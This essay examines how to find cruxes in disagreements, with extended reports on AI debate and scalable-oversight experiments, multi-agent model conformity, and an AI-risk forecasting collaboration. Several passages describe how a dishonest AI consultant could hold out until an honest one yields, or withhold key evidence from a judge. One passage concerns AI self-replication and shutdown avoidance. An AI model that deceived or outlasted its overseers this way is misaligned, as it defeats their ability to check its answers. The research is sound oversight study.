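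### Listing disagreements before arguing one

People who disagree about many things also have to choose where to start. In August 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original proposal for AI debate. Yudkowsky suggested that, before discussing anything in depth, they take turns stating beliefs that the other might reject. The listener would use the height of his hand to show how much he disagreed, from the floor for very little to high in the air for a lot.

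In *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began with the difficulty of superalignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are far more capable than people to do what we want. He said he expected current human institutions, or anything close to them, to be unable to solve it, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. They moved on to other disagreements, including how Irving's new organisation, Resolution, hoped to make a difference, before arguing at length about scalable oversight.

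A survey like this takes little time and can stop people from spending the whole session on whichever disagreement came up first. It also reveals claims that one side wrongly expected the other to reject. But a raised hand shows only how much someone disagrees, not which part of the claim they reject. Yudkowsky's claim combines a view about how hard the technical problem is with a view about how competent institutions are, and Irving could have rejected either. They would still have to consider the two views separately to find the crux.

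### Disagreement Resolution, turn by turn

Jiang and colleagues automated the search for a crux with a protocol called Disagreement Resolution. It uses two AI models, called consultants, and a weaker model as judge. Unlike the consultant in ordinary consultancy, neither is assigned a side. Each answers the question independently, and the protocol begins if their answers differ.

Suppose the question is what happens to the temperature of an ideal gas when it expands into a vacuum inside an insulated container. One consultant answers that the gas cools, because an expanding gas does work and loses energy. The other answers that the temperature stays the same. After they have exchanged these opening arguments, each turn goes as follows:

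1. Each consultant reads both of the previous arguments and extracts a crux, which can be a disputed premise, a step of inference or a sub-question. Here it is whether the gas does any work when it has nothing to push against.
2. Each updates its confidence in the two answers in light of the crux and the discussion so far.
3. Each either retains its own answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument. The first consultant sees that a gas expanding into a vacuum does no work, and adopts the second's answer.
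4. If the answers now match, the discussion stops. Otherwise it continues, for up to five turns in the experiments.

The judge takes no part in the discussion and reads the transcript at the end. Each consultant picks its own crux, so the two may name different ones, whereas double crux requires a shared one. The consultants can even adopt each other's answers in the same turn, so that they swap sides and still disagree.

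Jiang and colleagues define three possible outcomes. In a truth consensus, both consultants end with the correct answer. In an agreement trap, both end with the same wrong answer. In a disagreement collapse, they still differ when the turns run out. Ordinary debate always ends in disagreement collapse because the debaters may not change sides.

The judge's accuracy then depends on how often each outcome occurs:

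accuracy ≈ (1 − a) × P(truth consensus) + (1 − d) × q × P(continued disagreement)

Here a is the small chance that the judge rejects an answer both consultants accept, and d is the small chance that the judge picks neither answer when the consultants still differ. q is the judge's chance of picking the correct one of the two answers, which is one half if the judge can only guess. Agreement traps add almost nothing, because a judge who follows the consultants will be wrong.

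Suppose the consultants agree on the truth 60 percent of the time, agree on an error 38 percent of the time, and differ the other 2 percent. A judge who follows them when they agree and guesses when they differ will be right 61 percent of the time. If the judge always chooses correctly when they differ, that rises only to 62 percent. In debate, the judge has to choose every time, so accuracy is roughly q. The consultant protocol therefore helps a weak judge by leaving little to decide, and its success depends mostly on the consultants.

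### What the tests found

Jiang and colleagues tested the protocol on three sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. GPQA covers graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers more than 100 subjects. One pair of consultants was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The main judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. All these models date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind current ones. The researchers kept the 620 cases in which the consultants disagreed and exactly one was right.

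On average, judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with Disagreement Resolution and 49.2 percent with debate. Disagreement Resolution did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, consultants and question set. Judges with no help scored 19.6 percent. But one of the two consultants was always right, so choosing between their answers at random would have scored 50 percent, about the same as debate.

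Other comparisons are less favorable to the protocol. Judges who read the two consultants' independent arguments, without any discussion, scored 57.0 percent. Taking the stronger consultant's first answer would have scored 64.6 percent, although an overseer might not know which consultant is stronger. Discussion did better than the stronger consultant alone for GLM and Kimi, where judges scored 67.6 percent and Kimi scored 64.9. It did worse for GPT-4o and Claude. On HLE, Claude started with the right answer in 63.6 percent of their disagreements, but judges were right in fewer than 40 percent after the discussion.

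One reason for the difference was how readily the models gave way. GPT-4o adopted the other consultant's answer in 86 percent of its moves, sometimes correcting an error and sometimes giving up a correct answer. Jiang and colleagues emphasise calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They counted "high" confidence as 0.75 and measured the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower scores are better. A model that always reported high confidence would score about 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The consultants scored between 0.07 and 0.14 when right and between 0.41 and 0.55 when wrong. They usually reported high confidence whether they were right or wrong, so a judge could learn little from it.

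Since one consultant in each pair was right more often than the other, Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on samples in which each was right about half the time. Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons, so its lead does not come only from weaker consultants deferring to stronger ones. But the lead shrank as the judges got stronger, and debate eventually did better. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, Disagreement Resolution was 6.3 points ahead for the weakest judges and about 3 points behind for stronger ones. The researchers suggest that a stronger judge can follow a complicated argument and learn from the conflict itself.

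The protocol also assumes the consultants are honest. Jiang and colleagues say a dishonest model would be a similar problem for debate, but they did not test this, and there is reason to think it would be worse here. A dishonest consultant can hold its position until an honest one gives way, leaving nobody to object, whereas in debate the honest side has to keep arguing. The judge is also unlikely to catch the error. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the consultants ended in agreement on 607 of 619 questions, and the judge overruled them only twice. Nearly all the wrong verdicts were therefore errors that both consultants had accepted.

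An overseer also can't use an answer key, as the researchers did, to select only questions where one consultant is right. Both consultants may be wrong, or both may have a defensible view. Every test question had a known answer, so the protocol hasn't been tested on reasonable disagreements, and its design gives little reason to expect that it would handle them well. A consultant can keep its answer or adopt the other's, but it can't report that both are defensible. In the 12 cases where the consultants still differed at the end, the judge picked one of the two answers every time. Models that agree this readily might also settle on one answer to a question of values, and the judge would then never learn that there was a choice to make.

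### Going back to where the answers part

When an answer depends on a chain of steps, one early disagreement can produce many later ones. Suppose two models have to name the river that runs through the birthplace of a novel's author. They identify the same author, but one gives her birthplace as York and the other as Durham. They then name different rivers, and each is correct for the town given, so arguing about rivers would be a waste of time.

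*Where Reasoning Diverges* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for questions like this, called localized multi-agent debate. Several copies of one model each write out a solution, and the system breaks each solution into a list of single claims. If the final answers differ, the system reads the lists from the beginning to find the first conflict. The copies then debate only the steps that led to that point. In the example, they would discuss where the author was born.

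After this local debate, the system proposes a replacement for the disputed claim, with supporting quotations. The new claim must keep to the subject and relation in the question, and every quotation must appear word for word in the source text. If the claim passes both checks, it joins a shared record that later rounds may not reopen, and the copies redo the remaining steps from there. If it fails, the system falls back on a majority vote.

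In tests of ten models on four sets of multi-step questions, localized debate beat the best conventional method for every model, by between 1.3 and 6.5 percentage points averaged over the four sets. The most consistent gains came on MuSiQue, where questions take up to four steps and an early error can affect more later steps. Part of the benefit came from checking claims before accepting them. On questions where the check rejected at least one claim, accuracy was 56.0 percent with the check and 48.4 percent when the system accepted every claim.

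The earliest conflict isn't always the crux, though. Gao and colleagues' system doesn't estimate whether a conflict affects the final answer, so it could stop at a disagreement about the year the novel came out. A judge can check this by asking whether either side would change its answer if the other were right about the year. The method also treats reasoning as a single chain, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. A doctor who weighs four considerations for and against surgery has no first wrong step to return to, and no quotation can show how much weight each consideration deserves.

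### What kind of crux it is

Once the parties have found a crux, the judge can classify it by asking what would settle it. In the table, Ana and Ben now disagree about whether to give the cancer drug to another patient.

| Crux | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The disagreement disappears when the parties stop using a word | Ana says the drug works because it shrinks tumours, and Ben says it doesn't because nobody lives longer |
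| Fact | An observation or record could settle it, even if nobody has it yet | Ana thinks patients in the trial lived three months longer, and Ben thinks they did not |
| Inference | The parties accept the same facts but disagree about what follows from them | Both accept the trial result, but Ben doubts that it applies to this patient, who is much older than the people in the trial |
| Weighting of values | The parties accept the same facts and inferences but rank the outcomes differently | Both expect three more months with severe nausea, and only Ana thinks the time is worth it |

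The judge should check definitions first, because the other tests are unreliable until the parties mean the same thing by their terms. The judge should then look for disputed facts and inferences before accepting that the parties differ in values. If the crux is a fact, at least one party is wrong or guessing, and the judge should find out whether anyone has evidence that the others lack.

Inferences are the hardest to sort. Ben may have made a slip, or he may know something about older patients that Ana does not. But careful people can also disagree about how far a result carries over, as Christensen's two doctors did about simplicity and fit. Kokotajlo and Erdil had a similar crux. Patel reports that they differed over how well future AIs would treat people, and over how relevant it was that current AIs mostly seem nice. More examples of nice behaviour would not settle how much we can infer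 from it about far more powerful systems.

A crux may also mix questions of fact and value, as in Stevenson's wage dispute. If Ana and Ben disagree about whether the drug is "worth the risk", the judge should ask separately how large they think the risk is and how much risk they would accept, then classify each disagreement separately.

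## Sharing the evidence and seeing what remains

A judge who classifies a crux as a matter of fact or of values is predicting what would settle it. The judge can test that prediction by giving each party what the other knows and seeing whether they come to agree. If they do, someone was probably missing knowledge, and if they don't, something other than the shared evidence divides them.

Suppose two doctors, Ana and Ben, disagree about a diagnosis. The judge asks each separately how confident they are and why. They then exchange their scans and test results as well as their conclusions, and each restates the other's case until the other accepts the summary. Without these summaries, the judge could not tell whether a doctor found a scan unconvincing or never opened it. Finally, each says how confident they are now and what, if anything, changed their confidence.

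### Why sharing should bring agreement

A theorem gives some reason to expect the gap to close. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people who start with the same probabilities, called priors, and revise them correctly as they learn new things. It proves that if their revised probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have learned different things. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other can create it by telling each other their probabilities.

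It is not enough for each person to know the other's estimate. In an example adapted from Aumann, a hidden card is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Ana and Ben each estimate the chance that it is 1 or 4. Ana learns whether the card is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. Each knows what sort of clue the other gets.

The card is the 1. Ana knows that it is 1 or 2, so she puts the chance at one half. Ben knows that it isn't 4, so he puts it at one third. Each can work out the other's number, yet the numbers still differ, because Ben can't be sure that Ana knows his. As far as he can tell, the card might be the 3, and in that case Ana couldn't rule out that he had seen the 4.

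Now suppose they speak. Ana says "one half", which doesn't help Ben because she would say that with either pair. Ben says "one third", which reveals that the card isn't 4. Ana says "one half" again. If the card were 3, she would now say "zero", so Ben learns that it is 1 or 2 and moves to one half, agreeing with Ana, who never changed her number.

The proof starts with the set of possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open. The clues Ana might have seen divide this set into groups, one for each clue. Her probability must be the same in every group, or it would not be common knowledge, so it equals the probability across the whole set. The same is true of Ben's. Since they share a prior, the probability across the whole set is the same for both of them, so Ana's and Ben's probabilities must be equal.

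John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that this kind of exchange always ends in agreement if the two people share a prior, could have received only finitely many clues, and honestly announce their latest probability at every turn. Polemarchakis later showed that any two equally long finite sequences of probabilities can occur in such an exchange if they end on the same number. So a judge can't conclude that someone is irrational just because they held firm for several rounds or moved past the other person's estimate. Scott Aaronson found that people can reach approximate agreement in a conversation whose length depends on how closely they must agree, rather than on how much they know.

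Two debaters can agree on a probability without having pooled their evidence. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and Ana sees one while Ben sees the other. Each puts the chance that the coins match at one half, and hearing the other's estimate gives neither a reason to change it, even though together they know the answer. So the judge should have debaters exchange evidence as well as probabilities.

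The assumption of a shared prior is the hardest to defend. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people should differ in their probabilities only because they have different information, a view close to the uniqueness thesis. Aumann acknowledges that people who respect each other's opinions often "disagree heartily" about probabilities, which might count against Harsanyi, but he adds that each may suspect the other of a systematic bias. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that whatever makes data hard to share can also make it hard for people to establish each other's honest probabilities as common knowledge. Joseph Halpern and Willemien Kets showed that even people with a common prior can agree to disagree if what they hear is ambiguous, which is another reason to check definitions first.

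### A worked example

Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether a bridge has a hidden crack, and both start by giving a crack a probability of 0.5. Each inspection gives the right result 80 percent of the time, whether or not there is a crack, and the inspections err independently. Alice knows of one inspection that indicated a crack, and Bob knows of two others that indicated none.

The calculation is easiest with odds, where a probability of 0.5 is 1 to 1. An inspection is four times as likely to indicate a crack when the bridge has one (0.8 against 0.2), so a result indicating a crack multiplies the odds by 4, and a result indicating no crack divides them by 4. Alice's one inspection indicated a crack, so her odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. Bob's two indicated no crack, so his odds are 1 to 16, or about 0.06. When they share all three inspections, both arrive at odds of 1 to 4, or 0.20.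 Missing knowledge explained the whole gap between them, though both could still be wrong, since there is one chance in five that the bridge has a crack.

Now suppose Alice starts at 0.9 because she is more suspicious of old bridges. The three inspections bring her odds from 9 to 1 down to 9 to 4, or about 0.69, while Bob still ends at 0.20. Both have used the same inspections correctly. The judge should ask Alice where her 0.9 came from. If she has records of similar bridges cracking, she has more evidence to share, but if she has only a general suspicion, she and Bob have different priors.

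More evidence can still shrink such a difference. If three more inspections indicate no crack, Alice's probability of a crack falls to about 0.03 and Bob's to 0.004. So if two people still disagree about a fact after sharing their evidence, that may be a reason to collect more.

People can also agree on the probability and disagree about what to do. If p is the probability of a crack, L is the loss from leaving a cracked bridge open, and C is the cost of closing a sound one, closing the bridge makes sense when:

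p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + L)

Suppose Alice thinks that leaving a cracked bridge open is nine times as bad as closing a sound one. She would close the bridge if the probability of a crack were above 0.10. Bob thinks it is only twice as bad, so he would close it only above one third. At 0.20, Alice would close the bridge and Bob would not.

| Starting point | Before sharing | After sharing | What remains |
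|---|---|---|---|
| Both start at 0.5 | Alice 0.80, Bob 0.06 | Both 0.20 | No disagreement |
| Alice starts at 0.9, Bob at 0.5 | Alice 0.97, Bob 0.06 | Alice 0.69, Bob 0.20 | Different priors |
| Both start at 0.5 but weigh the costs differently | Alice 0.80, Bob 0.06 | Both 0.20 | Whether to close the bridge |

One more inspection would settle what to do in the last case. It would move both of their estimates either to 0.50, where both would close the bridge, or to 0.06, where neither would. They would still weigh the costs differently, but that difference would no longer affect the decision about this bridge.

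### Should a clinic adopt AI-supported mammography?

We seldom know how reliable real evidence is. Suppose Ana and Ben run a breast-screening clinic where two radiologists read every mammogram. Ana wants to adopt AI-supported reading now, and Ben wants to wait.

The best evidence for them to share is a Swedish trial. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

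The trial could correct Ben's beliefs if he expects more false alarms or missed cancers in the AI group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group, compared with 73.8 percent in the other. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that reading workload also fell by 44 percent.

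Ana may be wrong about something too. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI support reduced cancer diagnoses by 12 percent in the years after screening. The AI group had 82 of these "interval" cancers and the other group had 93. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the trial did not establish a reduction. Gommers and colleagues set out to test whether AI support was at most 20 percent worse on this measure, and the result met that standard.

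Neither Ana nor Ben can learn from the trial whether AI support saves lives. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. According to ecancer, screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. That leaves 65 more cancers in the AI group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. The extra 65 are probably some mixture of chance, cancers that AI support caught early, and harmless ones. Harmless cancers would also inflate the detection figures, since each one that screening finds counts as a success. Later screening rounds could help separate these explanations, because if AI support caught cancers early, fewer should turn up in that group later.

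The clinic also has to ask whether the result applies to it. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography device and moderately to highly experienced radiologists. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a clinic there could not assume the same reduction in workload.

Informed people disagree about what to do next. Topol, in *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I*, argues for adoption now. He acknowledges that nobody has shown better survival, but thinks "it is not hard to connect the dots" from the figures on interval cancers. The UK National Screening Committee's *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) warned of unnecessary treatment and anxiety, and a later review for the committee found the evidence insufficient in quality and quantity. The review predates the full Swedish results, so its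 disagreement with Topol may come partly from missing knowledge. England is now collecting more evidence. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), a trial announced in November will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

Suppose Ana and Ben have read all this and both guess that half of the extra cancers are harmless. Screening with AI support found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, so if they are right, about seven women would get earlier treatment for a cancer that would have harmed them, and about seven would get treatment they did not need. Ana thinks this is worth it, especially when radiologists are scarce, but Ben does not. Neither has overlooked anything, so their disagreement about adopting AI support now is reasonable. If later results showed that only one in twenty of the extra cancers was harmless, Ben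 might change his mind.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

A much longer exchange brought its participants hardly any closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. People who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 worked together to find out why they disagreed. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

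The 22 participants were in two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting events) and two experts in the field. The concerned group consisted of experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

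The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 percent. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4, rather than to argument. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

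The participants also looked for cruxes that events could settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if a group found this, and the concerned group would be reassured if it found the opposite. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average. The groups also tended to have different cruxes. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, so evidence that moved one group would often not move the other.

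Differences over timing explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. Severe harm included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A judge who asked only about catastrophe by 2100 would have missed how much the groups agreed on.

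They also began from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. These starting points resemble Alice and Bob's different priors, except that the two groups can't inspect the future several times to reach agreement.

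The disagreement may not have been reasonable in every respect. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly, and someone can spend 80 hours on a question without giving up a bias. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is probably because a change among trusted peers would indicate surprising new evidence, but participants could also have wanted to fit in. Small changes in belief are not unusual in such projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

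### Debaters who can't concede

Unlike the forecasters, a debater with an assigned side is not free to change her mind. If the rules require Alice to argue that the bridge has a crack, she will keep arguing that whatever the inspections found, so the judge can learn nothing from her persistence.

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) argues that giving a language model an adversarial role changes which continuations it is likely to produce, so it can offer coherent arguments that it would rarely produce otherwise. This helps a judge who wants to hear objections, but the judge learns what someone could argue, which may be very different from what the model would conclude without an assigned role.

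To apply the test, an overseer can give all the evidence to fresh copies of the model without assigning them sides, and ask each for a probability. If they all give about 0.20, the original disagreement came from the assigned sides. If they still disagree, the overseer can ask them for their cruxes. The copies should see the original inspection reports, since a transcript might omit some or make one side's case sound stronger than the evidence supports.

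Assigned debaters can still help the judge find missing knowledge. If Alice produces an inspection report that Bob had not mentioned, the report is relevant whatever her motive. The judge should treat evidence from people with a stake in the answer the same way. A company that sells mammography software may never concede that a clinic should wait, but its trial data could still be sound.

### Agreement without evidence

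When a gap closes, the judge still has to check whether evidence closed it, because a model can give way easily, as GPT-4o did when it readily adopted its partner's answer in Disagreement Resolution. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in groups of models that discussed questions in medicine, finance, ethics and other subjects. They compared 3,211 multi-round discussions that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a correct one.

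Reasoning errors occurred in 35 percent of both the failed and the successful discussions. Afterwards, the models agreed too early in 71 percent of the failures and 20 percent of the successes, and they kept a mistaken view of the problem in 60 percent of the failures and 8 percent of the successes. Many failures emerged in the second round, when the models first saw one another's answers. Increasing the group from three models to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and the larger groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer. All the models had openly available weights, and some were small, so stronger models may give way less often.

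It can be reasonable to change your mind because of someone's opinion. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, writing on Econlib, describe another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". If Bob has read inspection reports that Alice hasn't, his estimate of 0.06 is evidence for her even before she sees them. But if both have read the same report, his opinion can help her only by suggesting that she has misread it.

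Mistaking shared evidence for independent evidence can also make people too confident. Suppose Alice and Bob have seen the same inspection, which indicated a crack, and both are at 0.80. If each thinks the other's opinion comes from a separate inspection, they count the one inspection twice, multiplying the odds by 4 again, and both arrive at 0.94.

Models may share errors as well as evidence. Chang and Chang point out that when a model checks its own answer or compares several of its answers, agreement may reflect what its training made it likely to write rather than what is true. Pitre and colleagues found that groups of copies of one model communicated better than mixed groups but were worse at recovering from mistakes. They suggest the copies share blind spots.

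This matters when a system uses agreement to decide whether to investigate further. *MediHive* describes a medical system that starts a debate only if fewer than a set share of its agents, such as 80 percent, give the same answer. This saves effort on easy questions, but if nearly all the agents misread a test result in the same way, the system skips the debate that might have caught the error.

A judge can check for conformity by recording each model's answer and evidence before the models see each other's. A model then sees only its partner's answer in one run and only its partner's evidence in another. If both models had the same documents from the start and one changes its answer after seeing only its partner's answer, it should be able to identify the mistake it corrected. If it can't, the judge should keep its original answer on record and treat the question as open.

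### When each party has part of the evidence

The opposite problem arises when parties with different facts agree before sharing them. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the best choice becomes clear only when group members combine what they know. In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose among candidates for student president. Groups usually chose the best candidate when every member had all the information, but usually didn't when it was scattered among them, because they tended to discuss the information they already shared.

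Language models have a similar weakness. In *HiddenBench* (2025), Li, Naito and Shirado gave the members of a group different facts and had them discuss which option to choose. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents often failed to combine their facts, even when the researchers varied the instructions. Across the 15 models tested, neither larger models nor those trained to reason at length were reliably better. Today's best models are newer than all 15 and may do better.

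This is a hard case for a judge because the models may sound as though they have shared everything. Suppose three models advise on which of two drugs to give a patient. All three know that drug A is cheaper, but only one has read that the patient is allergic to it. If they talk mainly about price, they may all recommend drug A, and the judge would then see no sign that anything is missing.

Access to evidence seems to help more than a larger group of models. On two sets of multi-step questions, Pitre and colleagues found that letting models look up information cut the share of wrong answers from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. The study did not deliberately give the models different facts, so it did not test whether they could pool what they knew. But an overseer who has the documents does not have to rely on the models to share them. In the drug example, the overseer can give the patient's full record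 to all three models, then ask each again which drug it recommends.

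## Whether debate supplies what a judge does not know

Debate is for judges who can't read everything the debaters have read, or can't follow it. An overseer who can give every model the patient's full record does not need a debate to reveal the allergy. Experiments since 2022 suggest that debate is good at passing on facts from a text, but helps less reliably when the judge has all the facts and struggles to reason about them.

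### Debates about short stories

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read a story and argue for one of two answers, citing up to three short passages. Judges then had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also saw the passages but not the arguments.

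The writers had not replied to each other, which might explain why their arguments didn't help. So Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes per decision. Judges were right 74.8 percent of the time with the story and the passages, 72.8 percent when they also had the arguments, and 72.2 percent when they had the counter-arguments too. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the results gave no sign that the arguments or counter-arguments helped.

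These judges could search the story themselves, but the judges in Michael and colleagues' experiments had to rely on what the debaters quoted. Software marked each quotation as genuine, and most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, although debaters revealed only 3.5 percent of the story on average. The judges had never read the stories, which were fiction, so they had no opinions of their own to defend.

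The opponent mattered because a lone consultant can leave things out. Michael and colleagues found that in 52 percent of the consultancies judged wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46 percent of the debates judged wrongly, the honest debater had overlooked important evidence in the story. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did. It was also poor at defending false answers, which made consultancy easier to judge.

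In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. They had each debater write up to 16 versions of an argument and used the one another model rated most persuasive.

| Experiment | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
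| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Persuasive skill helps a judge when both sides have it and the side defending the correct answer has better evidence to quote. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy, even though a judge who knows what is missing could ask for it.

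Kenton and colleagues then tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. When only the debaters could read an article, debate helped all but the weakest judge. But every judge did better when it read the article than when it relied on the debate.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, science and logic questions with nothing hidden from the judge. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after a debate between copies of itself. Debate still beat consultancy, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

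### What a quotation can and can't do

A quotation can give a judge a fact, but not the ability to check what follows from it. One of Parrish and colleagues' questions is about an alien ship's main concern. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer adds that the masters are bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the ship's machine saying that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The judges had the relevant line, but they still had to decide whether it supported the claim that the masters were bounty hunters.

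The other writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this, but a judge can reason that if the story did mention them, the writer defending that answer would have quoted the line. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters quoted less per round than consultants did because a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it.

Khan and colleagues think their result depends on quotations that the judge can trust. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is correct, and the judge couldn't tell.

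When the dispute is about whether one line of a proof follows from the line before, the judge already has both lines, so quoting them adds nothing. A debater can explain the step, but a judge who can't tell good reasoning from bad may not be able to tell a good explanation from a bad one either.

Sometimes a debater can replace the difficult inference with an easier check. Suppose Alice claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, and shows that it holds for the first 39. Bob tells the judge to try n = 40. That gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the judge needs only multiplication to see that Alice is wrong. A counterexample can let a judge recognize a faulty inference, just as a quotation can supply a missing fact. But if Alice's claim had been true, no single example could have proved it.

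### Critics of code and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports the most detailed test of judges who can see everything. In each trial, one copy of a model, the proposer, wrote an answer to a problem, and a second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. After two rounds of speeches from both, a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. Nobody assigned it a false answer, so the comparison was fairer than in the earlier experiments. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A program could check the answers to both kinds of problem.

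The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", they combined two figures: precision P, the share of those verdicts that were right, and recall R, the share of such answers that the judge identified. The combined score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct and a judge accepts all 100. The judge is 80 percent accurate but has not caught a single error. Its F1 is 0.89 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

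Debate helped in three of the five pairings. The table gives its advantage over consultancy in points, with macro-F1 scaled from 0 to 100. It also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking, such as tracing the code on a new input.

| Debater and judge | Task | Advantage of debate | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
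| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers, so it could add little to what the judge already knew. Those judges also checked less after receiving the critique and tended to summarise it. In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage was not enough on its own.

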